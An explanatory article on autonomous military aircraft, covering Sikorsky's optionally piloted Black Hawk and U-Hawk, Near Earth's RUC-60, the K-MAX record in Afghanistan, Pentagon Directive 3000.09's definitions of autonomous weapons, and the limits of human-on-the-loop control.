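# Autonomous helicopters, ground robots and AI helmets in military use

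## Which tasks are being automated

Armies are testing pilotless helicopters, along with ground robots and small drones that those helicopters carry forward. They are also testing helmets whose software marks possible threats in a soldier's view and sends the soldier's orders to machines. Makers and officials call much of this equipment autonomous. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human control, so the term means little unless the task is specified.

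In an imagined resupply mission, a platoon on a ridge is short of water, ammunition and batteries, and enemy drones watch the only road up. A cargo helicopter with nobody aboard takes off from a base 50 miles away, follows a route that a planner entered that morning, and climbs over a power line missing from its map. A few miles short of the ridge, it releases two scouting drones, a type the US Army calls launched effects, which fly ahead and send back video. The helicopter lands in a clearing, and a tracked robot, or uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), carries the crates down the ramp and starts uphill. Meanwhile, software detects a figure at the treeline in the drones' video, and a soldier on the ridge sees a box around it in the helmet display, labeled "possible threat". The figure may be an enemy scout, a farmer, or a member of the platoon returning from patrol.

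### Moving, sensing, deciding, using force

The story involves four tasks. Moving means getting a machine from one place to another without hitting anything, and the helicopter, the drones and the robot all do it on their own. Sensing means collecting signals and picking objects out of them. Cameras and detection software do this and produce the box in the display. Deciding what is a target means judging that the figure is hostile and that attacking it is permitted. Nobody has done that yet. The box is a guess about a shape, and the soldier still has to make the judgment. However, detectors raise false alarms, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it (automation bias). Using force means firing a weapon, and no machine in the story carries one.

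A helicopter can complete a whole flight without anyone touching the controls and still have no authority over whether anyone shoots. Skill at one task is also poor evidence of skill at another. A system that can avoid wires, which is a problem of geometry, may be unable to tell a scout from a farmer, which depends on clothing, behaviour and recent local events.

Weapons can also be autonomous without modern AI. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself. Finding a radar takes no modern AI because its transmissions reveal its position. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update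 to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* that autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence are not synonyms. Kahn (2023) adds in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that years of debate conflated the two, which made it harder to write sensible policy for either.

Sensing and deciding are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. If software marks four figures and misses a fifth, the soldier may never consider the fifth. If it ranks the four, the soldier will probably look at the top one first.

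Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and checking the result. Sensing is the first and last step, with deciding and using force in between. Moving is mostly outside the chain. A helicopter carrying crates is not part of a kill chain, but its drones become part of one as soon as their video reaches somebody who can shoot.

Command and control is the people, authority and communications through which a commander directs forces. In a crewed helicopter, much of it is in the cockpit, since the pilot in command can wait, turn back or pick another clearing. In the imagined mission, it is unclear who may order any of those things, even if the flight software is good. The aviation unit launched the helicopter, the platoon leader needs its cargo, and someone else far away may be controlling the drones.

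### The wording of Directive 3000.09

The usual American definitions for deciding on and using force come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The department now also calls itself the Department of War, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 that requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The definitions below are from the January 2023 version.

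An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting here means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A weapon that a person can override still counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets with no further input. Under the directive, such a weapon is called operator-supervised, and its design must let the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

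A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the hit, as long as the operator chooses the targets. Fire-and-forget missiles also count as semi-autonomous, even those that lock on only after launch, if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on.

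A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial scouts detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive leaves open whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, software is working out which tanks the operator meant, which looks a lot like selecting targets.

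The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous, so it does not apply to the helicopter, or to the robot while it carries only crates. Mounting a machine gun on the robot would bring it under the directive. If the armed robot could also choose its own targets, the design would ordinarily need approval from senior officials.

Outside the directive, people more often describe human control as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human is in the loop when they must approve each action, and on the loop when the machine acts and they can stop it. Just Security roughly matches in-the-loop control to semi-autonomous weapons and on-the-loop control to operator-supervised ones. The match is inexact because an operator who selects a tank formation approves the attack only once, but the weapon may then strike several times.

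Directive 3000.09 contains neither phrase. It requires that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Even before the directive's 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, was correcting the belief that US policy requires a human in the loop. The belief has persisted inside the department. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official cites the directive for the claim that a human operator has always been in the loop, though the directive contains no such statement.

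The meaning of "human in the loop" also shifts. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new edition describes human-in-the-loop systems as ones in which a human initiates actions. It also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor. A soldier can initiate an action, such as sending a drone out to search, without approving any particular strike.

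A weapon may be able to do more on its own than its users allow. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that it can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack. The same aircraft could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on its settings and its users' orders. A change of policy might therefore make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous without any visible change to the machine.

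A remotely supervised machine is in a "lost link" state when its radio connection to its operator has failed. It can then do only what people decided in advance, such as turn back, land or continue along its route. The first version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets in that state. The 2023 version drops that sentence, but its definition of "semi-autonomous" implies the same restriction.

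### Why armies want fewer people aboard

Cheap precision weapons are one reason to automate transport helicopters. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed to the spread of "low-cost, high-precision strike" when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A transport helicopter is large, costs millions of dollars and may carry more than a dozen people, and a much cheaper weapon can bring it down. Reuters also cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which gives some idea of the danger to people within a drone's range, though it doesn't measure helicopter losses.

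Supply runs are an obvious place to start automating because they are dangerous and hard to disguise. Troops at the front regularly need water and ammunition, the enemy knows roughly where they are, and there are few routes to reach them. Armies are also short of personnel, and every crewed aircraft needs several trained people.

The US Army's plans go well beyond supply. Its guidance of October 1, 2026, which The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* summarizes, calls for faster fielding by fiscal year 2028 of resupply boats, combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and "autonomous fires" (artillery, rockets and missiles). The summary does not specify which task each machine would do alone. This omission matters much more for a rocket launcher than for a resupply boat, because a launcher could be called autonomous for driving itself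 to a firing position or for choosing its targets.

### What a helicopter crew does besides flying

The Black Hawk, the US Army's standard transport helicopter, holds two pilots, two crew chiefs and up to 11 passengers, according to Citizen-Soldier Magazine's *What It's Like to Fly*. A crew chief is a soldier who looks after the aircraft and rides in the cabin. A company commander quoted in *The Crew* (Stuart, 2017) says that every flight has at least one crew chief and that combat flights always have two.

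The U.S. Army's *Aircrew Training Manual, Cargo Helicopter, CH-47D/F* (2013) sets out the division of work in detail. It covers the Chinook, a bigger cargo helicopter, so Black Hawk practice will differ in places. One pilot handles the controls and looks outside, and the other acts as "mission manager". Beyond flying, the crew has these duties:

- The pilot who is not flying updates the navigation system, enters changes of route and keeps the aircraft on schedule.
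- The same pilot sets the radios and copies down messages. If the radios fail, this pilot looks for the fault while the rest of the crew keeps watching outside.
- In a hover before departure, the pilot who is not flying compares the engines' actual torque with the planned figure and checks the fuel. The pilot in command then decides whether the aircraft can complete the mission. The crew repeats the check if the load grows by 1,000 pounds.
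- Everyone watches an assigned sector and calls out other aircraft, obstacles and unintended drift. Wires are hard to see at night.
- Before touchdown the crew confirms that the landing area is suitable and clear, and crew members in the cabin move about to cover every side. A Black Hawk's pilots cannot see 53 feet of their own aircraft, as Pahon notes in *Learning the ropes as a Black Hawk crew chief* (2011).
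- The crew chief inspects the aircraft before flight, guards against fire while the engines start, and secures the aircraft afterwards.
- The crew chief seats the passengers, decides where the cargo goes, and guides the pilots over a load that hangs beneath the helicopter, out of their sight. Lockheed Martin's *Crew Chief Training*, a course from the Black Hawk's maker, also includes the rescue hoist.
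- The crew chief watches for enemies, identifies targets together with the pilots and fires the door gun.
- All of them respond to emergencies, from a failed intercom to enemy fire.

Some of these duties are calculations from instrument readings, which software can do. Others are manual, such as strapping down crates and hooking up the hanging load. If no crew chief flies with the cargo, soldiers at either end of the route have to do this work. Someone also still has to maintain the helicopters, which crew chiefs do in addition to flying. Stuart's company commander mentions inspections at 40 and 120 hours.

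Door gunnery is perhaps the hardest duty to automate, because one person senses, helps decide and uses force. Pahon describes a trainee's first aerial gunnery lesson, in an Afghan valley. Children were running along the road under the helicopter, waiting to collect the spent brass and sell it. The instructor delayed the first live run until they were clear. If the helicopter's cabin were empty, nobody would be looking out of its window to notice the children.

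## The Black Hawk that can fly without its pilots

Software can now fly a Black Hawk helicopter from engine start to shutdown. Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin company that builds the Black Hawk, has a system for this called MATRIX, a kit of computers, sensors and software for existing aircraft. A helicopter with the kit is optionally piloted, meaning it keeps its cockpit but can fly with a reduced crew or none. According to FlightGlobal, the newest version can switch between full automation, a reduced crew, and the usual two pilots and a crew chief.

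### From a tablet to the rotor blades

An operator can use a touchscreen tablet to plan the helicopter's route, either before the flight or in the field, and change it while the helicopter is in the air. The operator can also give a single order, such as to fly to a certain point and hover at a certain height. Starting up and shutting down take one touch each, according to TWZ's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test In U.S. Military Exercise*.

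MATRIX then plans the flight from goals and constraints that the operator supplies, Igor Cherepinsky, the director of Sikorsky's prototyping group, explained in AIN's *Sikorsky Looks To Future with Matrix* (2022). A goal might be a clearing on a ridge, and a constraint might be a valley to avoid. In flight, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) map the ground and anything standing on it in three dimensions. If a mast or a hillside blocks the planned path, the software finds another. Near the destination, it looks for a place to land. Lockheed Martin's *MATRIX Technology* lists landing site selection among the system's functions on Sikorsky's other test helicopter, an S-76.

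The last step is to move the helicopter along the path. A helicopter pilot steers by changing the angle of the rotor blades. Changing all the blades equally makes the aircraft climb or descend, while changing them unevenly around the circle tilts it and moves it forward or sideways. In a standard Black Hawk, mechanical linkages carry the pilot's hand movements toward the rotor. Sikorsky replaces them with fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer moves the blades in response to electronic commands from either a pilot's stick or MATRIX. The computer also corrects small drifts by itself, which the Army expects will make the aircraft steadier and easier for pilots to handle in poor visibility.

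An ordinary autopilot can also fly a helicopter along a route. It steers from one waypoint (a set of coordinates) to the next, and whoever chose the waypoints has to make sure nothing solid lies between them. Cherepinsky describes the guidance on existing drones as "sophisticated autopilots following waypoints". With MATRIX, the person sets the goal, and the software chooses the points in between and keeps revising them. In his example of a search over water, an autopilot would fly a grid, while MATRIX estimates how far the person has drifted, accounts for what its sensors can detect, and flies a pattern that may look random to a human. He says it found the target about 30% faster in flight tests and simulation.

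It is less certain how much of this planning the helicopter does in ordinary use. Lockheed Martin's *Command an Autonomous Black Hawk Helicopter from 300 Miles Away* (2024) describes a system that "acts fully independently", avoids threats and optimizes its route. A year later, TWZ described it more modestly as a semi-autonomous helicopter that flies preset routes and has "a degree of automated obstacle avoidance". Both descriptions could fit the same aircraft if most of its missions have been easy enough that the first route worked.

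Cherepinsky also told AIN that MATRIX does not rely on machine learning for decisions in which a failure would be terrible, and that no military version would make weapons decisions. But outside companies can write software that commands MATRIX. In California in April 2025, a firm called Rain connected its wildfire-fighting program to MATRIX. People designated an area of interest, and Rain's program found the fire with an infrared camera, picked out the hot spot, planned the approach and commanded the flight and the water drop. An air strike involves much the same steps. Cherepinsky's assurance covers Sikorsky's own software, but a customer's own rules would determine what the customer connects to it.

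### When the radio fails

MATRIX does its planning on board the helicopter, so it does not need constant contact with an operator. Cherepinsky says that if nobody can communicate with it, it will still produce a plan and handle abnormal situations. It also runs through the aircraft's checklist continuously and can land quickly if something essential breaks. Sikorsky had demonstrated an automatic return to base by early 2022.

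A lost link is harder to handle than a broken part, because the helicopter may be working perfectly and the difficulty is knowing what its commander would want. Suppose the radio fails five miles from the platoon on the ridge. If the helicopter carries on, it may land in a clearing that the platoon left ten minutes ago. If it turns back, the platoon goes without ammunition, and an enemy could stop a delivery just by jamming the radio. If it circles until the link returns, it burns fuel and gives enemy gunners more time to hit it. Someone has to choose among these options before takeoff. Sikorsky's and the Army's public accounts of the Black Hawk do not give a general rule for that choice.

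### Flights with nobody aboard

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-shot research, began the program behind these flights more than ten years ago. It is called ALIAS, for Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System. The U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026) describes its aim as a removable kit that would automate aircraft already in service. Sikorsky's test helicopter, a rebuilt UH-60A (the original Black Hawk model), first flew in 2019 and always carried backup pilots until 2022.

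On February 5, 2022, at Fort Campbell in Kentucky, a pilot flipped a cockpit switch from two to zero, got out and walked away. The helicopter ran its checks, started its engines and took off. Lambert's *No Pilots?* (2022) puts this first flight at about ten minutes. On a second flight later that day, the helicopter spent 30 minutes avoiding simulated skyscrapers of downtown Manhattan. Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022) reports that an onboard simulation supplied the obstacle data, so the flight was a good test of whether MATRIX could replan a route quickly, but not of whether its sensors could detect a real building. A third flight followed two days later.

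Sikorsky and DARPA ran more demanding tests that October at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, again with nobody aboard. In one mission the helicopter carried 400 units of real and simulated blood for 83 miles, dropping into a valley and flying as low as 200 feet at 100 knots (115 mph) so that the terrain would help hide it. In another it took off with a 2,600-pound load on a 40-foot sling and flew for half an hour toward a landing zone, until it was redirected because of a simulated threat near the site. An operator on the ground took control with a radio and a tablet, had the helicopter release its load, and landed it nearby to pick up a casualty, played by a manikin. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA's Autonomous Black Hawk Flies Logistics and Rescue Missions* (2022) presents the flights as proof of safe and reliable resupply. The second mission is decent evidence that a person on the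 ground can redirect an uncrewed helicopter in flight, but the helicopter did not have to detect the threat itself, because people told it where to go.

The three Yuma flights totaled 2.4 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter*. Including the first two flights in Kentucky, the helicopter flew for about three hours with no one aboard.

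Several of the better-known demonstrations since then have had pilots in the cockpit. In October 2024, Stephanie Hill, a Lockheed Martin executive who is not a pilot, used a tablet at an Army convention in Washington to order a Black Hawk in Connecticut to take off, hover, fly a circuit and land. Lockheed Martin gives the distance as 300 miles (480 km). Safety pilots sat in the helicopter without touching the controls. Sending the orders from that far away tested the data link more than the flying, which would have been the same if she had stood at the edge of the airfield.

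In 2025 a Marine Corps team visited Sikorsky's headquarters and commanded the same helicopter from eight miles away to bring them a hanging load. They also wanted to see landings in brownout, when dust from the rotor's downwash hides the ground, and saw them in a simulator, according to Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025). The S-76 also made a real flight that day around a virtual obstacle course.

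### A sergeant and a water tank

The most realistic trial so far took place in August 2025 at Northern Strike, a yearly exercise in Michigan. For the first time, a service member rather than a test pilot or engineer had full control of the helicopter. He was a sergeant first class in the National Guard who was not an aviator and had trained for less than an hour.

From a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, the sergeant planned a supply run and sent the helicopter to a point 70 nautical miles (about 80 miles) away. He then had it fly racetrack patterns over the lake for two parachute drops. On another sortie, the helicopter hovered while soldiers hooked a 2,900-pound water tank underneath. It did the same six times with launch tubes for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. In a mock medical evacuation, a soldier with no pilot training commanded the helicopter from on board, landed it at a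 rough site and passed the patient to a crewed Black Hawk parked tail to tail with it.

Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) calls the attachment of the water tank an "autonomous hookup". The software kept the helicopter still while soldiers on the ground attached the tank by hand. Soldiers in the cabin pushed out the parachute loads. TWZ reports that a safety pilot was aboard on every sortie because the exercise took place in civilian airspace, where US rules restrict uncrewed flight.

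A steady hover is still useful, because pilots need years to learn to hover over a hanging load, even with a crew chief guiding them. Ramsey Bentley, who works in business development at Sikorsky, told TWZ that soldiers on the ground found the helicopter steadier than one flown by a human. If an operator asks for a ten-foot hover, he said, "it holds a 10-foot hover". The operator now stands outside the aircraft and can see the load directly. Sikorsky has therefore automated part of the crew chief's job and left the rest to a person on the ground.

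None of this is much evidence about reliability. When Sikorsky introduced MATRIX, it estimated that uncrewed aircraft were lost about once per 1,000 flight hours and aimed for once per 100,000, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Unveils MATRIX Technology to Advance VTOL Autonomy* (2013). Lockheed Martin's *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026) reports more than 1,000 flight hours by April 2026. Even if no aircraft was lost in that time, this is too few hours to test the goal. At the old rate, a fleet would get through 1,000 hours without a loss about 37% of the time (1/*e*) by chance. To be 95% confident of meeting the new rate, Sikorsky would need roughly 300,000 hours without a loss. Having a safety pilot aboard also makes the loss count harder to interpret, because it leaves out any crash the pilot prevented.

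### The Army's own aircraft

All of those Black Hawk flights used Sikorsky's own helicopter. In October 2024 DARPA gave the company $6 million to install MATRIX on an Army UH-60M, the model still in production. The Army confirmed in March 2026 that it had received the modified helicopter, which it calls the H-60Mx. It is the first optionally piloted Black Hawk with full fly-by-wire controls in the Army's fleet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration Of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026).

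Army test pilots and engineers will study how well people can control the helicopter from the ground, how it performs on its own in complex missions, and how to use it to keep soldiers safer. These goals suggest that the earlier demonstrations left much unresolved. Brigadier General David Phillips, an Army acquisition official, said in Defense Daily's *Army’s Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy* that the Army will also use the helicopter to develop the interfaces between MATRIX and the flight controls and to "determine the best sensor packages". So the Army has not settled which sensors an autonomous Black Hawk should carry, and the helicopter's ability to detect wires or choose a landing site depends on them.

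The Army does not appear to have published any results from these tests. Lockheed Martin has reported the one notable flight since the delivery announcement. It said in April 2026 that two Black Hawks had recently flown side by side autonomously, but it did not give the date or say whether pilots were aboard.

If the tests go well, a program named Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler is supposed to adapt the kit to fit hundreds of Black Hawks. Phillips expects the work to also speed up automation of the MV-75, a faster tiltrotor aircraft that should reach its first unit in fiscal year 2030.

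### Near Earth's argument about the crew

The Army is also paying a smaller company, Near Earth Autonomy of Pittsburgh, to convert the UH-60L for uncrewed flight. The UH-60L is an older model that the Army is retiring by the hundred. The Army announced the $15 million deal in April 2025. Near Earth calls its version the RUC-60, for Responsive Uncrewed Capability, and its flight software Captain. Sikorsky's kit is meant to help pilots as well as replace them, while the RUC-60 is primarily a cargo aircraft. Near Earth wants it to carry up to 8,000 pounds without a crew or continuous radio contact.

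The RUC-60 made its first fully automated flight, including takeoff and landing, in the summer of 2025 in Tullahoma, Tennessee, with a commercial autopilot moving the controls. On November 19, 2026, it flew a harder set of exercises there. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that operators more than 45 nautical miles away told it to hold. It followed the terrain at 300 feet, used a long-range lidar to spot obstacles earlier and steer around them, and checked unprepared landing areas for slopes and other hazards. Ryan does not say whether anyone was aboard. These are Near Earth's own results, and more flights are due in 2027.

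It would be unfair to compare the two helicopters by their best flights, because nobody has flown them over the same course. MATRIX has far more flight hours, has flown with nobody aboard and has been operated by soldiers. But the RUC-60 scanned real ground and obstacles in its November flights, while MATRIX's Manhattan was virtual. Neither company has published how often its system misses a wire or approves a bad landing site, which are probably the two numbers a commander would want most.

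Near Earth's engineers have publicly given more thought to what is lost without a crew. "Once you remove the pilot, you have to re-evaluate the entire operation," Lyle Chamberlain, the chief technology officer, told FlightGlobal. He argues that the software has to take on the crew's whole role, including responsibilities that people take for granted. His colleague Samuel Dinnar includes every procedure, from walking up to a cold helicopter on the flight line to shutting it down afterwards. By that standard, a resupply mission requires more than a good landing, because someone or something must also check the straps, notice if the load shifts, and confirm that the people in the clearing are the ones who asked for ammunition.

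Sikorsky could reply that it doesn't need software for all of this, because soldiers at each end can do the rest, as they did in Michigan. That is probably right for delivering water to a secure base. But the reply gets weaker as the landing zone gets more dangerous, and the case for flying without a crew is strongest in dangerous landing zones.

### What K-MAX did in Afghanistan

The one long combat record to compare with these demonstrations is more than ten years old. It belongs to the K-MAX, a single-seat cargo helicopter from Kaman Aerospace that Lockheed Martin helped turn into a drone. The US Navy Department bought two of the drones and three ground control stations for $45.8 million, hoping to take truck convoys off roads full of buried bombs, according to Fort Worth Business Press' *Robotic helicopter completes Afghanistan mission, back in US*.

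A K-MAX made the first delivery on December 17, 2011, carrying about 3,500 pounds of food and supplies from Camp Dwyer to Combat Outpost Payne in roughly an hour and a half. The Marines had planned a six-month trial but kept the two helicopters for two and a half years, according to Defense One's *Marines' trail-blazing unmanned helicopter returns home* (2014), and then put them into storage. Early on, the pair flew about six missions a day and once lifted 28,800 pounds in one day. By the end they had moved more than 4.5 million pounds over thousands of missions, by Lockheed Martin's count (2014). So a fairly simple uncrewed helicopter could do routine supply work in a war, against an enemy with few ways of jamming its radio or shooting it down.

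One of the two crashed on June 5, 2013, while flying rations to an outpost in Helmand province. A Marine spokesman confirmed in Roth (2013), *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan*, that it was in autonomous mode, with no pilot input. The Marine lieutenant in command and the Lockheed Martin contractors supervising the flight expected a 15 mph headwind at the landing zone, but the helicopter met a tailwind. Its 2,000-pound load began to swing more and more widely in its net. The operators tried too late to turn the aircraft into the wind, and the $11.1 million helicopter crashed on the landing zone, hurting nobody.

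Military investigators concluded that the crash was preventable, according to *Why pilots couldn’t stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (Lamoth, 2014). They found that the operators did not step in fast enough, and that people near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and a warning that the aircraft was out of control. A pilot aboard would have felt the load pulling. The operators, who were at Camp Bastion, were responsible for stopping the aircraft if something went wrong but lacked the information to recognize when it did. Human-on-the-loop control often has this weakness, and a better tablet does not remove it.

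Better flight software might have saved the K-MAX. MATRIX has flown with hanging loads in Arizona, Connecticut and Michigan, and a computer that senses a load swinging can react before a person notices. But the public accounts of those flights do not include wind conditions, so they do not show whether MATRIX would have saved the K-MAX.

### From pilot to mission manager

The Army's Chinook manual already calls the pilot who is not flying the "mission manager." When MATRIX is flying, both pilots can do that job, or one of them can stay behind. In DARPA's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first uninhabited flight* (2022), Stuart Young, who ran ALIAS, described the benefit as letting pilots concentrate on managing the mission instead of the mechanics of flight. DARPA insisted at the time that the goal was not to have helicopters flying empty.

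FlightGlobal expects the Army's pilots to use the attention this frees to oversee drones released from their own helicopters. Jay Macklin, a former Black Hawk pilot now at Sikorsky, makes the same point in Lockheed Martin's *How Autonomous Black Hawks Will Transform Front-Line Resupply* (2025). Pilots may therefore end up no less busy than before. Their work would also move closer to the kill chain, since watching drone video is part of finding targets.

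Sikorsky's managers now talk just as readily about flying without pilots, and the company sells a separate cargo version without a cockpit. On a flight without pilots, whoever holds the tablet is the mission manager, and there may be several. In an example Bentley gave TWZ, a soldier at the loading point starts the helicopter and enters the mission, and the aircraft flies off by itself. At the other end, "another operator can take command" and land it or have it drop the load.

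Passing the tablet between operators divides authority that a pilot in command would hold for the whole flight. At Yuma, the operator on the ground had the helicopter drop its cargo and collect a casualty instead, which was sensible because the scripted demonstration involved only one unit. In a battle, a different unit might be waiting for the cargo and object to the change. MATRIX can act on instructions from several people at different points in a flight, but the Army still needs procedures that establish who may give an order, which the H-60Mx is supposed to help develop.

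Bentley says the system needs "an operator, not a pilot", and the sergeant's flights in Michigan support him on one point, that an hour of training is enough to use the tablet. But an hour will not teach anyone to judge whether landing on a gusty ridge is worth the risk to an expensive aircraft. Someone with that judgment could approve each landing from a distant headquarters, but that would again require a dependable radio link.

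### Enemy fire, jamming and colored smoke

No published account of the MATRIX and RUC-60 flights mentions anyone jamming the helicopter. A jammer can cut the link to the tablet and drown out the satellite signals that aircraft use to find their position. MATRIX's onboard planning helps if the link is cut, but coping without satellite signals would depend on how well it can navigate by its other sensors, and Sikorsky has offered little public evidence of that. Army Recognition's *US Army receives first autonomous H-60Mx Black Hawk helicopter* reports, without naming a source, that the Army will pay particular attention to this kind of interference in its tests.

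MATRIX is also untested against enemy fire. Lockheed Martin writes that the system can sense and avoid enemy threats, but its accounts of the flights do not describe the system detecting one. The threat at Yuma was scripted. Flying low down a valley, as the helicopter did there, is a good way to avoid radar but is less useful against a soldier with a machine gun on the valley's rim, whom a door gunner might have seen.

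An autonomous helicopter also has to communicate with troops at the landing zone, a problem that FlightGlobal reports both Near Earth and Sikorsky still have to solve. In a fight, troops and aircrew talk by radio to understand the situation, and the troops mark the spot with colored smoke, infrared strobes or hand signals. Recognizing the color of smoke isn't enough, because an enemy can throw smoke too, so crews commonly name the color they see and wait for the troops to confirm it. A soldier might also wave the helicopter off at the last moment because a gun has started firing from the far side of the clearing.

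Giving the troops a tablet is the obvious substitute, and it worked in Michigan, where they were not under fire. In a firefight, one soldier would have to stop fighting to look at the screen, and the tablet would be no use if its link failed. Software that could understand shouted radio calls and arm signals would let that soldier keep fighting, but it would have to judge what people mean, and learning to avoid obstacles does not prepare it to do so.

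## The U-Hawk, a cargo helicopter with no cockpit

Sikorsky has also built an uncrewed Black Hawk, the S-70UAS U-Hawk, by removing the cockpit, seats and crew stations from a retired Army UH-60L. Two clamshell doors form the nose, and part of the floor drops down as a ramp. Soldiers can drive a small vehicle into the cabin from the front, and can load or unload while the rotors are turning. MATRIX flies the helicopter on commands from an operator with a tablet.

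Removing the cockpit also saves money. According to TWZ's *UH-60 Black Hawk Cargo Drone With Clamshell Nose Breaks Cover (Updated)*, Cherepinsky told reporters that each of the U-Hawk's flight computers costs tens of thousands of dollars, compared with hundreds of thousands for one on an aircraft that carries people. The U-Hawk does not currently have to meet the same safety standards. In Washington Examiner's *Sikorsky unveils new autonomous Black Hawk helicopter* (2025), Bentley says it also saves on crews' pay and training. But the safety of soldiers working under the rotor and beside the ramp will depend on those cheaper computers.

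### What it can carry, and how far

The U-Hawk has 25% more cargo space than the UH-60L, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Converts BLACK HAWK® into U-Hawk™, A Battle-Ready Autonomous UAS* (2025). Shephard's *Sikorsky emphasises localised Black Hawk conversion for uncrewed U-Hawk*, also citing Sikorsky, puts the increase at 20%. The aircraft should carry 7,000 pounds inside or 9,000 pounds on the hook underneath, and four of the military's standard cargo containers, twice as many as a Black Hawk. Sikorsky also says it can fly itself 1,600 nautical miles to a distant theater, or loiter for 14 hours, without refueling. The company published all these figures before the aircraft had flown.

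No single flight could achieve all of them. The extra 25% is volume, which helps with long or bulky cargo, such as a pod of six HIMARS rockets, but the maximum gross weight is the same as it was with a cockpit. The aircraft also can't carry 16,000 pounds by combining its internal and hook limits, because Sikorsky caps the total load at 10,000. Four containers sharing that allowance could average no more than 2,500 pounds each. TWZ reports that some containers would hang underneath, where they add drag and shorten the range.

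Fuel counts toward the weight limit too:

empty weight + fuel + cargo ≤ maximum gross weight

Suppose the U-Hawk can carry 12,000 pounds of fuel and cargo combined and burns 800 pounds of fuel an hour while loitering. (Both figures are illustrative, not Sikorsky's.) Fourteen hours of loitering would then take 11,200 pounds of fuel and leave 800 pounds for cargo. A full 10,000-pound load would leave 2,000 pounds for fuel, enough for perhaps two hours of ordinary flight. TWZ thinks the U-Hawk probably needs extra tanks in the cabin to reach its stated range and endurance, and those tanks would fill much of the space Sikorsky gained by removing the cockpit.

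The U-Hawk is medium-lift by helicopter standards, though people often call it a heavy-lift drone. FlightGlobal's *Near Earth Autonomy plans additional test flights of UH-60L autonomous demonstrator* describes the role of the RUC-60, a conversion of the same model, as medium-lift. The Army's heavy-lift helicopter, the Chinook, can lift more than twice as much as the U-Hawk. The heavy-lift label makes more sense in comparison with other drones. Rich Benton, who runs Sikorsky, said many of them carry 100 or 500 pounds.

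### Moving 42,000 pounds

Suppose a battalion needs 42,000 pounds of water, food and ammunition. At 7,000 pounds per flight, carrying it all inside the helicopter takes at least six flights. It could take more because bulky goods can fill the cabin before they reach the weight limit, and a helicopter lifts less in hot weather or at high altitude.

Supplying a more distant landing zone can require more flights, because the extra fuel leaves less weight for cargo. This estimate again allows 12,000 pounds for fuel and cargo together. It also assumes that the U-Hawk cruises at 120 knots, burns 1,000 pounds of fuel an hour with a load, refuels only at its base and keeps an hour's fuel in reserve. For a landing zone *d* nautical miles away, it must take off with 1,000 × (2*d*/120 + 1) pounds of fuel. The rest of the 12,000 pounds can be cargo, up to the cabin limit of 7,000 pounds.

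| Distance one way | Flying time, round trip | Fuel at takeoff | Cargo per flight | Flights needed | Fuel burned in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 nautical miles | 1 hour | 2,000 lb | 7,000 lb | 6 | 6,000 lb |
| 300 nautical miles | 5 hours | 6,000 lb | 6,000 lb | 7 | 35,000 lb |
| 480 nautical miles | 8 hours | 9,000 lb | 3,000 lb | 14 | 112,000 lb |

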